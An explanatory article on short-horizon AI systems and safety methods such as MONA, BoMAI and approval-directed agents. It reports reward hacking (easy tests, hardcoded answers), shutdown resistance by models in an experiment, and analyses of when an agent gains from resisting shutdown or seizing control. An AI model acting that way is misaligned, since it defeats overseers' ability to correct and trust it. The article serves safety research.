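# Short-horizon AI systems and long-term investments: how far ahead a system optimizes and how far ahead its advice reaches

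## Two horizons: what counts for the system and what its advice is about

A short-horizon (or myopic) AI system has a score or goal that depends only on what happens soon. Such a system can still work on questions about the distant future. A chatbot that is scored at the end of each conversation can answer a question about a pension, and an agent that is rated after every action can help plan a flood barrier meant to last a century.

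Interest in these systems comes mostly from AI safety research. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, addresses reward hacking, or getting a high score through behaviour the designer would reject. Some reward hacks take several steps. In one of the paper's experiments, a language model wrote tests for some code and then wrote the code. Ordinary training taught it to write very easy tests, which its code then passed. A model whose score for writing the tests ignores everything that happens afterwards has no such reason to make them easy. The worry is that this short horizon would also make a system useless for anything that pays off late, such as a retirement fund or a ten-year research programme. Whether that happens depends on whether the short horizon applies to what the system optimizes or to what its advice covers.

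### The two definitions

A system's *optimization horizon* is how far into the future outcomes count towards its own score or goal. Its *horizon of concern* is how far into the future the outcomes covered by its advice, task or standards extend. A short-horizon system has a short optimization horizon, whatever its horizon of concern.

The phrase "horizon of concern" adapts one from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose report *Scheming AIs* (2023) asks whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power. Carlsmith's example is a laboratory that trains a chatbot on short conversations, scoring it when each one ends, and still wants it to refuse help with a bomb that will not go off for a decade. Written standards for AI behaviour can also cover effects that far ahead. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of how its Claude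 models should behave, asks the model to weigh a user's "long-term flourishing" along with the user's immediate interests. That sets a long horizon of concern but does not specify how far ahead the model's own reward reaches.

### Reward, step, episode, discount factor, overseer

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training in which a system acts, receives a number called the *reward*, and changes so that actions with high rewards become more likely. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) divides this process into *steps*, each consisting of one action and the response to it. A step has no fixed length in real time. The chapter's examples of actions range from setting the voltage of a robot's motors to deciding whether to go to graduate school. An *episode* is the series of steps over which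 training adds up reward, such as one game or one trip through a maze.

Training may give later rewards less weight than early ones. The *discount factor*, with the usual symbol γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. If R₁ is the reward for the current action, R₂ the one after it, and so on, the system learns to maximize

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

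When γ is 0, only R₁ remains, and Sutton and Barto call this case "myopic". When γ is between 0 and 1, later rewards count for progressively less, with no sharp cutoff. A rough measure of the horizon's length is the sum of all the weights, 1/(1 − γ), which is 5 steps at γ = 0.8 and about 33 steps at γ = 0.97.

The *overseer* is the person, group or model that scores the system's actions. A game needs little oversight because its rules determine who has won, but advice about a pension has no such rules, so somebody has to judge it.

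### One client, two advisers

Suppose a client asks whether to spend a sum of money or invest it. Spending yields 110 today, while investing yields 300 in ten years and nothing before that. Both figures are certain.

System A's goal is the client's wealth, with a discount factor of 0.8 a year. After ten years of delay, the 300 has a weight of 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, so investing is worth 300 × 0.107 ≈ 32. Spending is worth 110, so System A recommends spending.

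System B receives a single score today, from an overseer who reads its recommendation and discounts the client's outcomes by a factor of 0.97 a year. The overseer multiplies the 300 by 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.737, so recommending investing scores about 221, while recommending spending scores 110. System B therefore recommends investing, even though nothing that happens after today affects its score.

System B has the shorter optimization horizon. The client's wealth in year ten keeps about a tenth of its weight in System A's goal and has no weight in System B's. System B recommends the plan even though it is a *long-term investment* in the strict sense, a cost paid now for a benefit that arrives after the system's optimization horizon has ended. A short horizon harms advice when it applies to the client's outcomes, but does not necessarily do so when it applies only to the adviser's own score.

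Sutton and Barto note that a system which maximizes immediate reward will generally lose access to later rewards. This does not make System B's advice bad, because the overseer has already included the later benefit in the immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues build their method on this kind of score, far-sighted approval, which is given now for how useful an action seems for the long run.

System B's foresight comes entirely from the overseer. The two options break even at a discount factor of about 0.905 a year, since 300 × 0.905¹⁰ is roughly 110. An overseer who used 0.90 would value the investment at about 105, and System B would recommend spending. This arithmetic can't determine which discount factor is right. A client with an urgent debt may have good reason to take the 110, and an overseer who ignored the debt would misjudge the client's interests.

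The example also assumes that the overseer knows the figure of 300. Suppose a rival scheme will actually pay 250 in ten years, but the overseer expects it to pay 400. The overseer's score for recommending it is 400 × 0.737, or about 295, so System B recommends the worse scheme. If System A knew the true payoffs, it would have no reason to prefer the scheme that only looked better.

### Four combinations

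Either horizon can be short or long, which gives four cases.

| | Short horizon of concern | Long horizon of concern |
|---|---|---|
| **Short optimization horizon** | A video feed that earns its score from the next click picks the next clip. | A surveyor who collects a flat fee on delivery reports on whether a house will stand for fifty years. |
| **Long optimization horizon** | A café owner who hopes for twenty years of custom recommends today's soup. | A couple plant an orchard to leave to their children. |

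System A belongs in roughly the same group as the video feed, although its horizons are a few years long. Askell and colleagues are thinking of products like the feed when they warn that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interest but harms them in the long term.

System B is like the surveyor, whose fee does not depend on whether the house stays standing. The client therefore relies on someone competent checking the report when it arrives. A real surveyor also has a reputation to protect, and perhaps a lawsuit to fear, and both lengthen the optimization horizon. An AI system that gets one score today has neither, so the client depends entirely on the check at delivery.

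The café owner's long view leads to honest advice about soup. But this combination of a long horizon and short-term advice is also what worries safety researchers most. An AI system with distant aims of its own might give good short-term advice for a long time because good advice keeps it in use, and the advice alone would not show how far ahead the system was optimizing.

### Short-sighted training and short-sighted motivation

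The advisers' goals in the example are stipulated, but someone building a real system chooses how to score it and only partly controls the goal that results. In *short-sighted training*, no reward depends on anything that happens after a certain point. A finished system has *short-sighted motivation* if nothing after that point matters to what it is trying to achieve.

In *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), Xu and Hubinger distinguish "reward", which the training environment gives an agent, from "utility", which the agent is internally trying to maximize. In their view, short-sighted training may produce short-sighted thinking but is not enough to ensure it.

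Carlsmith gives the example of a company that trains a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The model might learn the goal of collecting coins for ten minutes, or of collecting them over all time. Both goals can lead to the same behaviour and reward within the ten minutes, and nothing that happens later affects training, so training cannot directly correct the longer goal. Carlsmith calls goals like this "beyond-episode goals" and offers an analogy with evolution, which has run for only a few billion years but has produced some people who plan on a scale of trillions. This loose analogy shows that such goals can arise, but it is little evidence of how often they do.

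Carlsmith defines an episode as the period over which training can penalize a model for ignoring consequences. If training ran from January to July, that period is at most six months and may be much shorter. A developer who calls a convenient unit, such as one conversation, an episode still has to check whether it matches that period.

An attempt to build System B could also produce a system with long-term goals. Carlsmith considers a company that immediately rewards a model for actions that look good for the company's long-term profit. The model may come to pursue the immediate reward, as System B does. If the scoring is accurate enough, it may instead come to pursue long-term profit itself, since that also earns full marks. So the better overseers are at rewarding far-sighted advice, the less they can tell from the scores alone whether the adviser's own goal is still short-term.

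Short-sighted motivations can differ in how far ahead they look. Redwood Research's January 2026 essay *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes systems that seek reward on the whole current episode from systems that seek only the return on the current action, meaning the discounted rewards that training credits to that action. When training gives one reward at the end, as is common for language models, the two behave identically, but they could behave differently later. A system that seeks reward on the episode has a long optimization horizon if it treats its entire period of use as one episode.

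*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about what trained models pursue. The researchers studied several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training, and made two copies of the model at each stage. One copy learned from invented documents that the grader preferred a certain style of code while another authority, such as the user or the developer, preferred the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. Copies from later stages tended more to follow what they had learned about the grader, while no comparable trend appeared between the other authorities. This suggests that training moved the model towards pursuing its score. Højmark and colleagues state that their definition does not distinguish between pursuing the score for its own sake, which would be short-sighted,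 and pursuing it as a means to some later end, which would not.

Farquhar and colleagues similarly claim only that their method removes the incentive that training would otherwise give for multi-step reward hacking. A model could still pick up the motive from another part of its development.

### Next-word prediction

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained on immediate scores but can write about the distant future. In the main early stage of training, a model reads existing text and learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one), and each prediction is scored immediately. The resulting model will still write about the sea level in 2100, because people have written about it and because predicting the next word of such a text well requires keeping track of what the text is about. Farquhar and colleagues also cite the coherent paragraphs these models write as evidence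 that short-sighted training can produce behaviour that is coherent over a longer span.

Next-word training is only partly short-sighted. The post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023) distinguishes thinking about the future, valuing later results, and taking account of the consequences of one's own output. Next-word training rewards the first. For example, working out how an opponent could reply helps to predict a move in a record of a chess game. Training also gives value to later predictions in the same text, because computation done at one word remains available at later words and training adjusts it to be useful there. As long as people wrote the text, however, training does not reward steering events, because the text already exists and no prediction can change it. Carlsmith accordingly warns against treating a single next word as an episode.

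Experiments have tested how much language models prepare for later words. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) trained models with no learning signal passing back from later words to earlier computation. Their results on ordinary language suggested that the features useful for predicting the current word were mostly the same ones useful for predicting later words, though preparation specifically for later words increased with model size. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found models with an internal representation of an upcoming word, such as "accountant", that caused them to write "an" rather than "a". This ability also increased with size, but even the large models they studied seldom planned far ahead. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports signs of such planning in 23 openly available models.

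These distances are measured in words, and they don't limit how many years ahead a text can cover. A model that prepares only a few words ahead can still write about the next century. Its advice may be bad, though, because a model that has learned to predict what people write about pensions has also learned their common mistakes.

### What the builder has to find out

A person deciding whether to rely on a short-horizon system for long-term work faces two questions. The first is whether the system can recommend long-term investments well when the overseer must estimate the distant payoff and the system is rewarded according to that estimate. The second is whether the system can carry out an investment that requires ten years of payments, when each payment is a new step with its own score and its own opportunity to spend the money on something else.

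## Choosing how to keep the optimization horizon short

A builder has four main ways to keep a system's optimization horizon short. Discounting gives later rewards less weight. With a hard cutoff, rewards after the end of the episode don't count. Scoring each step alone moves that cutoff to the end of the current action. An expiring goal has a date after which nothing counts. These methods differ most in how much a very large payoff in the distant future counts.

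### Discounting

With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the effective horizon is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 steps, but payoffs beyond that point still count. A payoff 50 steps away has a weight of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so the system still prefers it to an immediate payoff if it is more than about 194 times as large. At 100 steps, it must be more than about 38,000 times as large.

| Delay before the payoff | Weight with a discount factor of 0.9 | Weight with a cutoff after 20 steps | Weight when each step is scored alone |
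|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 steps | 0.349 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 steps | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 steps | 0.00003 | 0 | 0 |

Even with a short horizon, a lasting stream of later rewards can outweigh an immediate reward more easily than a single later payoff can. For example, a stream of about 20 per step that starts 50 steps from now and never ends is enough to outweigh a single reward of 1 today.

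Discounting limits the horizon much more reliably when the reward is capped. If the reward at each step can't exceed 1, the discounted rewards from the fiftieth step onwards total at most 0.05. That can still decide between two nearly equal actions, but it can't justify a large sacrifice now.

The discount factor γ also affects whether a system gains by resisting shutdown. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an agent that earns a reward r and faces a probability p of shutdown at each step. Staying under human control is worth r/(1 − γ(1 − p)) to the agent. Seizing control permanently is worth γr/(1 − γ) − C, because the agent forgoes that step's reward and incurs a one-off penalty C.

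With γ at 0.99 and p at 1%, control is worth 99r, before subtracting what the agent sacrifices to get it, and staying put is worth about 50r. The agent would therefore give up to about 49r to take over. With γ at 0.9 and the same p, control is worth 9r and staying put about 9.2r, so even a takeover that required no sacrifice would be a slight loss. But if p rises to 5%, staying put is worth only about 6.9r, and taking over becomes worthwhile again. A discount factor low enough to deter a takeover in normal times may therefore fail to do so once the overseers grow suspicious. The model is biased towards predicting confrontation, because takeovers in it always succeed and the agent gives no weight to obedience.

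The length of a step also matters. If a system with a discount factor of 0.97 per year starts acting monthly and nobody adjusts the factor, it applies 0.97 every month, which comes to about 0.69 per year. Keeping the yearly factor at 0.97 would require a monthly factor of about 0.9975.

### A hard cutoff

A cutoff gives every outcome after it a weight of zero, however large the outcome is. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a paper on agents with limited computing power, defines a fixed deadline this way and treats it mainly as a constraint on the utility function. The environment continues after the deadline and the agent's earlier actions still affect it, but those effects don't change the agent's utility.

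Cutting off the optimization horizon at the end of the episode makes the agent indifferent to what happens afterward, but it doesn't make the agent careful. If two plans score equally within the episode and one of them ruins the client's fund next year, the cutoff gives the agent no reason to prefer the other.

A cutoff also doesn't restrain planning inside the episode, where a reward 19 steps away can count in full. If a robot has ten minutes to fold laundry and seizing control of anything important takes a day, it has no reason to begin. But if it could protect itself from being switched off early by spending two of its ten minutes, doing so could be worthwhile if it would otherwise probably lose more than two minutes of folding time.

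Language models can resist being shut down even when they have only a short task to finish and no long-term project. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 2% or less in o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. In a later test by Google DeepMind researchers, three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to comply, so the behaviour may come more from unclear instructions than from a drive to survive.

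### The sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combine a hard cutoff with a physical barrier. They want to rule out an agent that takes over the world to give itself full reward for the rest of its existence. Their design, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI chooses its text to maximize the total reward for the current episode. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn 0. The door opens only after the episode has ended.

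Even with a cutoff, an agent with an internet connection could change the outside world and use the change to raise its score before its episode ends. The room prevents this. BoMAI can reach the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until the last reward is final, so any power it gains outside comes too late to raise its score.

This holds only if the barrier is very tight. Cohen and colleagues describe a glass box surrounded by alternating layers of near-vacuum and concrete, with a metal cage to block radio waves. If the pressure sensors detect a leak, the apparatus erases the computer's memory and blows itself up. They think the operator's job would be much safer than coal mining.

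BoMAI also has to learn that outside influence is useless. It forms world-models, which are hypotheses about how its actions lead to observations and rewards, and it plans with the most probable one. One hypothesis is that the reward is the number the operator enters, and a rival is that it is the number stored in the computer's memory. Both fit the evidence equally well if nobody has tampered with the memory. But an agent that believed the rival hypothesis might try to trick the operator into arranging for tampering once the operator had left the room.

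Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalizing memory use. Each world-model starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the memory the model needs to simulate an episode and β is between 0 and 1. A model that tracks the outside world during an episode should need more memory than one that tracks only the room, so a small β gives it a much lower starting weight. They call a model benign if its rewards don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions caused during the same episode. Their theorem is that, as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI plans only with benign models from some episode onwards approaches 1.

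The proof assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, that the true description of the world is among the models BoMAI considers, and that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues offer preliminary evidence for the last assumption from ten simple control tasks, where agents for larger environments tended to use wider neural networks. These tasks are much simpler than modeling a room with a person in it.

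The guarantee also holds only eventually. For the period before then, they argue informally that BoMAI would learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knew enough about the outside world to make plans there. BoMAI also can't be built as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. A later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), still calls the design impractical.

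The room still allows long-term work. An operator could ask for a cancer research agenda, judge and reward it, then leave and spend ten years carrying it out. The restrictions apply to what BoMAI has reason to influence and leave the operator free to act on the text.

The drawback is that the operator must score the agenda before any of it has been tried. Cohen and colleagues note that BoMAI has an incentive to provide a convincing solution, and that correctness matters only as far as the operator can recognize it. They suggest that if a proposal proves faulty, a team of operators could return and ask BoMAI for the best argument against its next one. They also consider whether BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside to extort a high reward. The operator could defeat such a threat by not acting on the text after leaving, but would then lose the advice too.

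### Scoring each step alone

Farquhar and colleagues score each action by itself, which is equivalent to using a discount factor of 0 or an episode of one step. They analyse the effect on control incentives, where an agent has an incentive to control something if controlling it directly could raise the agent's score. Ordinary training gives an agent choosing an action an incentive to control every later state and reward, while step-by-step scoring limits that incentive to the current state and reward.

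The agent still optimizes its current reward, so it can flatter the overseer or oversell its plan within a single step, and this method does not protect against that. The method also depends heavily on what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues end a step when the agent receives a reward or a response that it could react to, so an agent that writes a 200-page investment plan without interruption has taken one step. They warn that very long or consequential steps are hard to evaluate.

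The main drawback is that the agent can't learn from later results that an odd-looking move was a good one. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which top players took for a blunder until after the game. An overseer scoring moves one at a time would probably have marked it down. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommended against training the systems of that time this way. A builder can partly offset this drawback by optimizing over several steps before each approval.

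### Goals that expire

A deployed system may keep running without the episode boundaries it had in training. An expiring goal has a time limit built in. For example, the goal could be to raise as much money as possible for a flood barrier by 31 December, with nothing after that date counting towards it.

Once the date has passed, an agent with this goal has no reason to do anything in particular, including switching itself off. A builder who wants it to stop can add a penalty for running past the date. Suppose the task lasts 600 steps, each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and the penalty is 60,000. An agent that fails to shut down with probability q loses 60,000q on average and gains at most 600 in return. So if some course of action is certain to end in shutdown, the best policy must keep q at or below 1%.

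Real agents can't be certain that their clocks are right or that their off-switches work. An agent that thinks there is a 0.1% chance of either failure faces an expected loss of 60. It might have reason to build a helper that checks on it afterwards, and the goal doesn't require the helper to expire. Raising the penalty increases the expected loss from these small doubts. The penalty also gives the agent no reason to accept being switched off early, since it would lose the remaining rewards.

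Another party with long-term aims can get around any of these limits by rewarding a short-horizon agent now, with whatever raises its score, for actions that matter later.

### Patience and shutdown

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) shows why it can be dangerous to skip these limits and give the agent a patient goal, such as the success of the client's project over thirty years. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

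In Thornley's example, an agent discovers facts. Suppose it is modestly patient and would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. Suppose also that it doesn't care whether it shuts down at the second step or spends that step discovering nothing and then shuts down. It must then prefer finding no facts at the first step and 101 at the second over finding 50 at the first and being shut down, so it will give up 50 facts to stay on.

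With a discount factor γ, the most the system would give up is γ × 101 facts, or about 91 at γ = 0.9, 40 at γ = 0.4 and none at γ = 0.

The general theorem covers any agent whose preferences meet four conditions:

- They don't depend on which other options are available.
- They are transitive, so that preferring X to Y and Y to Z means preferring X to Z.
- They are complete, so that the agent can rank any two options or is exactly indifferent between them.
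- They treat two histories as equally good if both have the same achievement at every step and the same shutdown time.

Whenever a patient agent would give up an earlier gain for a later one, it will also accept an earlier loss to prevent or cause shutdown, depending on which it prefers. The more patient it is, the greater the loss it will accept. Thornley considers impatient agents a promising option but notes that patience also helps make an agent useful. Making agents impatient works only if interfering with the shutdown button always requires a greater loss than the agent would accept.

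Thorstad objects that arguments of this kind leave out what happens when people ask an agent to stop. The request is evidence that carrying on would do harm, so an agent that cares about human wishes may prefer to comply. Such an agent could break Thornley's fourth condition, because it would no longer consider two histories with the same achievements equally good if it ignored a request in one of them. Thornley discusses the related idea of training agents to be averse to interfering with the button, and replies that nobody could be confident the aversion was general or strong enough. The disagreement is therefore largely about how reliably training can instil respect for such requests. A builder who can't verify that respect should assume that patience has the drawback Thornley describes.

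The two advisers from the earlier example show how an agent can give good long-term advice without caring whether it keeps running afterward. Suppose System A, whose goal is the client's wealth, now uses the same discount factor as System B's overseer, 0.97 a year. It then values investing at 111 more than spending, so it gives good advice. But if shutting it down tomorrow would lead the client to spend the money, staying on is worth that 111 to System A. System B gets its only score today, so it loses nothing if it is shut down tomorrow. The overseer should therefore take the long view when assessing the client's outcomes, while the agent's own score should end early. If an agent does need a long-term goal, having someone competent ready to take over the project reduces what the agent would lose by being shut down.

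Designers can also keep a system's horizon long and remove only its interest in survival. Thorstad describes work by Cullen and colleagues, building on Thornley's ideas, on agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent tries to do as well as possible in whatever time it has, but has no preference about how much time that is. The trained agents came close to this ideal in small grid worlds, where they collected coins and could lengthen the game by moving onto a button. They chose between short and long games almost at random and played each one nearly as well as possible.

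Thorstad objects that longer is often better. If the short game offers 1 coin and the long game 9, an agent that picks between them at random averages 5. With two possible lengths, the agent loses on average at most half of what the long game offers, but half the value of a thirty-year project is a large loss. These preferences suit a builder who can have people, rather than the agent, decide how long the work continues.

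### Comparing the options

All of these methods also depend on the trained system having the short-sighted motivation that its builder intended, which needs separate testing.

| Option | Strength of the limit | Cost in usefulness | What the builder must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting | Soft: a large enough payoff wins at any finite delay | Ordinary late payoffs lose most of their weight | That rewards have a cap, and that the factor fits the length of a step |
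| Cutoff at the end of an episode | Later payoffs have no weight, but planning within the episode is unrestricted | The score ignores late results | That training passes no credit between episodes |
| Cutoff with a sealed room (Cohen and colleagues) | As above, and outside effects come too late to affect the score | Text advice only, from a design nobody can run | The room, the assumption about memory and the operator's judgement |
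| Each step alone (Farquhar and colleagues) | Nothing after the current step has weight | Good strategies that the overseer can't recognize | The overseer's scores, and that steps are small enough to judge |
| Goal that expires | Nothing after the date has weight | The agent's own work must finish by the date | The agent's clock, and its off-switch if there is a shutdown penalty |
| Preferences only between equal lifespans (Thorstad) | No limit on patience, but no reason to live longer | Up to half the value when there are two possible lifespans | That results from grid worlds carry over to real work |

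Scoring each step on its own is usually best for a system that gives advice and then stops, because the whole job fits into one step and an overseer has to judge the advice anyway. An agent that must act many times before anyone can assess its work needs a longer episode. For such an agent, a hard cutoff with capped rewards is safer than discounting alone.

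## Putting long-term value into a short-term score

If a system is scored only on its current step, a payoff ten years away can affect its choice only if somebody includes an estimate of it in the score. In 2014, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an agent that works this way and called it "approval-directed".

### Approval-directed agents

Christiano's example has a human overseer, Hugh, and a machine, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. A goal-directed agent would instead choose actions by their results. In chess, such an agent would play the moves that win, while Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good.

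Arthur can therefore do no better than whichever of the two is the weaker judge. Hugh might still want the help, because his time is valuable and judging a proposal is usually easier than coming up with one. Christiano also expected such an agent to fail mildly. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur acts carelessly, and Hugh can see that something is wrong. By contrast, a capable agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake from anyone who might correct it. Christiano suggested raising the limit on Arthur's abilities over time by starting with a simple agent and an ordinary human overseer and strengthening both together.

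The ratings also have to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, Arthur expects 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for taking a detour, so it crosses. Now suppose Hugh gives 1 for crossing a sound bridge, 0.9 for the detour and −100 for driving onto a bridge that collapses. The expected rating for crossing falls to 0.99 − 1, or −0.01, so Arthur takes the detour. Similarly, an overseer who marked pension advice only as right or wrong would push a system towards plans that usually do slightly better but occasionally lose everything.

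### The one-step objective

Farquhar and colleagues turned a similar idea into a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. Ordinary training has the agent maximize the discounted sum R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, in which every term after R₁ depends on what happens once the agent has acted. MONA removes those terms and has the agent maximize

I₁ + A₁

Here I₁ is the immediate reward for the action and A₁ is the overseer's far-sighted approval, which covers everything that follows. For the client in the earlier example, spending the money has an immediate reward of 110 and an approval of 0. Investing it has an immediate reward of 0 and an approval of about 221, so the agent recommends investing.

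The agent can thus acquire foresight in two ways, which Farquhar and colleagues call "foresight-via-optimization" and "foresight-via-reward". Ordinary training reinforces early actions that lead to high rewards later, whether or not anyone understands why. In MONA, all the foresight comes from the overseer, the person or model giving the reward, so training reinforces only the long-term strategies that the overseer expects to work.

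MONA requires only a small change to a standard training program. The program lets the agent complete whole episodes, cuts each one into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward, and then updates the agent as usual. Developers who rate a chatbot's replies one at a time already do something close to this.

Approval can come from human scores, a hand-written formula, a model trained on people's preferences, or an AI rater that applies written principles. Producing a score can take far longer than the action it covers. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a score used in training could be based on a whole research project, which would suit a decision about a century of flood defence. They also suggest letting the agent explain its action before the overseer scores it, though a persuasive explanation may lead the overseer to approve a bad action.

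The short horizon does not by itself limit how good the agent can become at long-term work. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA produces an optimal agent if approval equals exactly how well the best possible agent would do on the rest of the task. If approval instead equals how well a particular expert would do on the rest of the task, the resulting agent earns at least as much reward on average as the expert. This is because it can copy the expert at every step, and it departs from the expert's choice only when another action has a higher value.

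These results assume perfect training and exact approval. Nobody knows exactly how a flood barrier would fare over a century under expert management, so approval would have to rest on an overseer's best guess. The proofs don't show how well the method works in that case.

### Looking several steps ahead

A builder can let the agent learn from some real results before approval takes over. Farquhar and colleagues call this M-step myopia. The agent's score includes the immediate rewards for the current step and the next M steps, followed by approval for the step after those. With M = 3, the agent maximizes

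I₁ + γI₂ + γ²I₃ + γ³I₄ + A₅

An agent building a computer model of a river could then learn from whether its code runs in the next few steps, while approval accounts for how useful the model will be over the decades engineers will use it. This is a hard cutoff with approval added at the end.

Rewards after the cutoff can still affect a step's score indirectly. With M = 3, the score for step 1 includes the reward at step 4, which depends on how the agent behaves at step 4. Training shapes that behaviour using rewards up to step 7, so rewards at step 7 can affect the score for step 1. Farquhar and colleagues find this effect hard to predict, but expect it to be milder than that of optimizing directly over the whole episode.

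A longer horizon usually makes an agent more capable and gives it more room for reward hacking, but neither effect is guaranteed. In a small decision problem in the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead gets a total reward of 91, the best possible. An agent that looks two steps ahead gets −91 because it takes a path that looks better over two steps but is much worse afterwards.

### What the agent has reason to influence

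The limit on control incentives described earlier is the paper's main theorem. Let S₁ be the state in which the first action earns its score, S₂ the next state, and so on. When choosing that action, a MONA agent has an incentive to control S₁, I₁ and A₁, but nothing later.

The proof uses a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward that counts for that action. In ordinary training, the first action affects S₁, S₁ affects S₂, and so on, with every state leading to a reward that counts. In MONA, only the rewards I₁ and A₁ count for the first action, and no arrow runs to them from S₂ or anything later.

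That arrow is missing only if the overseer gives A₁ without waiting to see how things turn out. Otherwise, later states affect the score and the theorem no longer applies. Farquhar and colleagues suggest one small exception for agents that use a computer. The overseer could see the immediate effect of an action, such as the page that opens after a click, to avoid approving obvious mistakes.

The theorem also leaves the agent a reason to influence A₁ itself, for example with a polished but wrong cost estimate. Farquhar and colleagues saw single-step reward hacking in their coding task, where the agent sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test. They discouraged this by penalizing long programs.

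Random errors by the overseer cause trouble even if the agent never tries to mislead anyone. Suppose an overseer scores 100 plans of equal merit, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 20 points. The highest score will on average be about 50 points too high. With only two plans, it would be about 11 points too high. An agent that searches many plans for the one with the highest score will therefore tend to find the plans that the overseer overrates most.

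For MONA, Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, provided no single step could do unacceptable harm. For an agent using a computer, they suggest grouping perhaps a hundred clicks and keystrokes into one step, since a single click gives the overseer little to assess. An overseer might judge a thirty-year investment plan better by scoring its assumptions, cost estimates and schedule separately.

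Removing an incentive also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. An action that looks good to the overseer could accidentally set up a later reward hack, which the agent then finds within its short horizon. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks. An agent with goals of its own might also use one approved action to commit its later selves to those goals. They connect this concern with Richard Ngo's objections to short-sighted training.

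### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce an approval score, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. Suppose an agent planning a flood barrier proposes paying for a soil survey.

1. The overseer imagines finishing the barrier without the agent and scores the survey by how much it would help. This is one of the safest methods, but a survey that only the agent could use earns no credit.
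2. The overseer assumes that the agent will carry on with the project and predicts how useful the survey will be, without seeing what the agent does next. The paper's main experiments with language models use this method, and the researchers expect it to be the right choice in many cases.
3. The overseer asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market. The agent can then earn credit for plans too clever for the overseer, who has to trust the predictor to mention any problems.
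4. The overseer finishes the barrier personally, either in a realistic simulator or in the real world, and scores the survey by the result. The agent could gain by writing a survey report that steers the overseer into a harmful choice that happens to score well.
5. The agent finishes the barrier in a simulator, and the overseer scores the survey by the result. If the simulator were perfect, the incentives would be much like those of ordinary training. With an imperfect one, the agent at least can't learn to exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks.
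6. The agent finishes the barrier in the real world, and the overseer calculates the score from what happened, as ordinary training would. This makes MONA equivalent to ordinary training.

Approval becomes less safe as it depends more on outcomes, because the score starts to reward consequences that the overseer didn't foresee or understand. Suppose the agent could hide a flaw in its early calculations that would help the barrier pass a later inspection. An overseer who only predicts the value of the calculations doesn't know about the flaw and gives no credit for it. If the score instead depends on a simulation that includes the inspection, the barrier passes and the flawed calculations score higher.

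The same filter also removes good ideas that the overseer can't recognize as good, though this matters less when the agent can explain them. An agent trained with MONA may propose something the overseer would never have thought of, as long as the overseer can see why it should work.

Waiting for the real outcome of an investment that lasts decades would take too long, so in practice the system's builder must either ask someone to predict the outcome or simulate it. Some researchers favour showing overseers a simulated outcome before they score an action, to reduce flattery, but Farquhar and colleagues think this brings back multi-step hacking. The score for an action must not depend on what that action went on to cause, but an overseer can still learn from how other people's barriers have fared.

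### Are prediction markets allowed?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if some event occurs, and the price serves as a forecast. The paper by Farquhar and colleagues lists such markets among the acceptable sources of approval, but also warns of a way they can end up rewarding hacking. A few months after it appeared, members of the team went further and said that an overseer shouldn't use a highly accurate predictor, such as a prediction market, to foresee the outcome and then rate that outcome.

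The apparent conflict comes from two different requirements. The first is that approval must not depend on what the action actually causes. A market price meets this requirement because it is set before the outcome. The second, stronger aim is for a trusted person to understand why the action is good. Traders don't need to understand this, because they make money by forecasting the result correctly.

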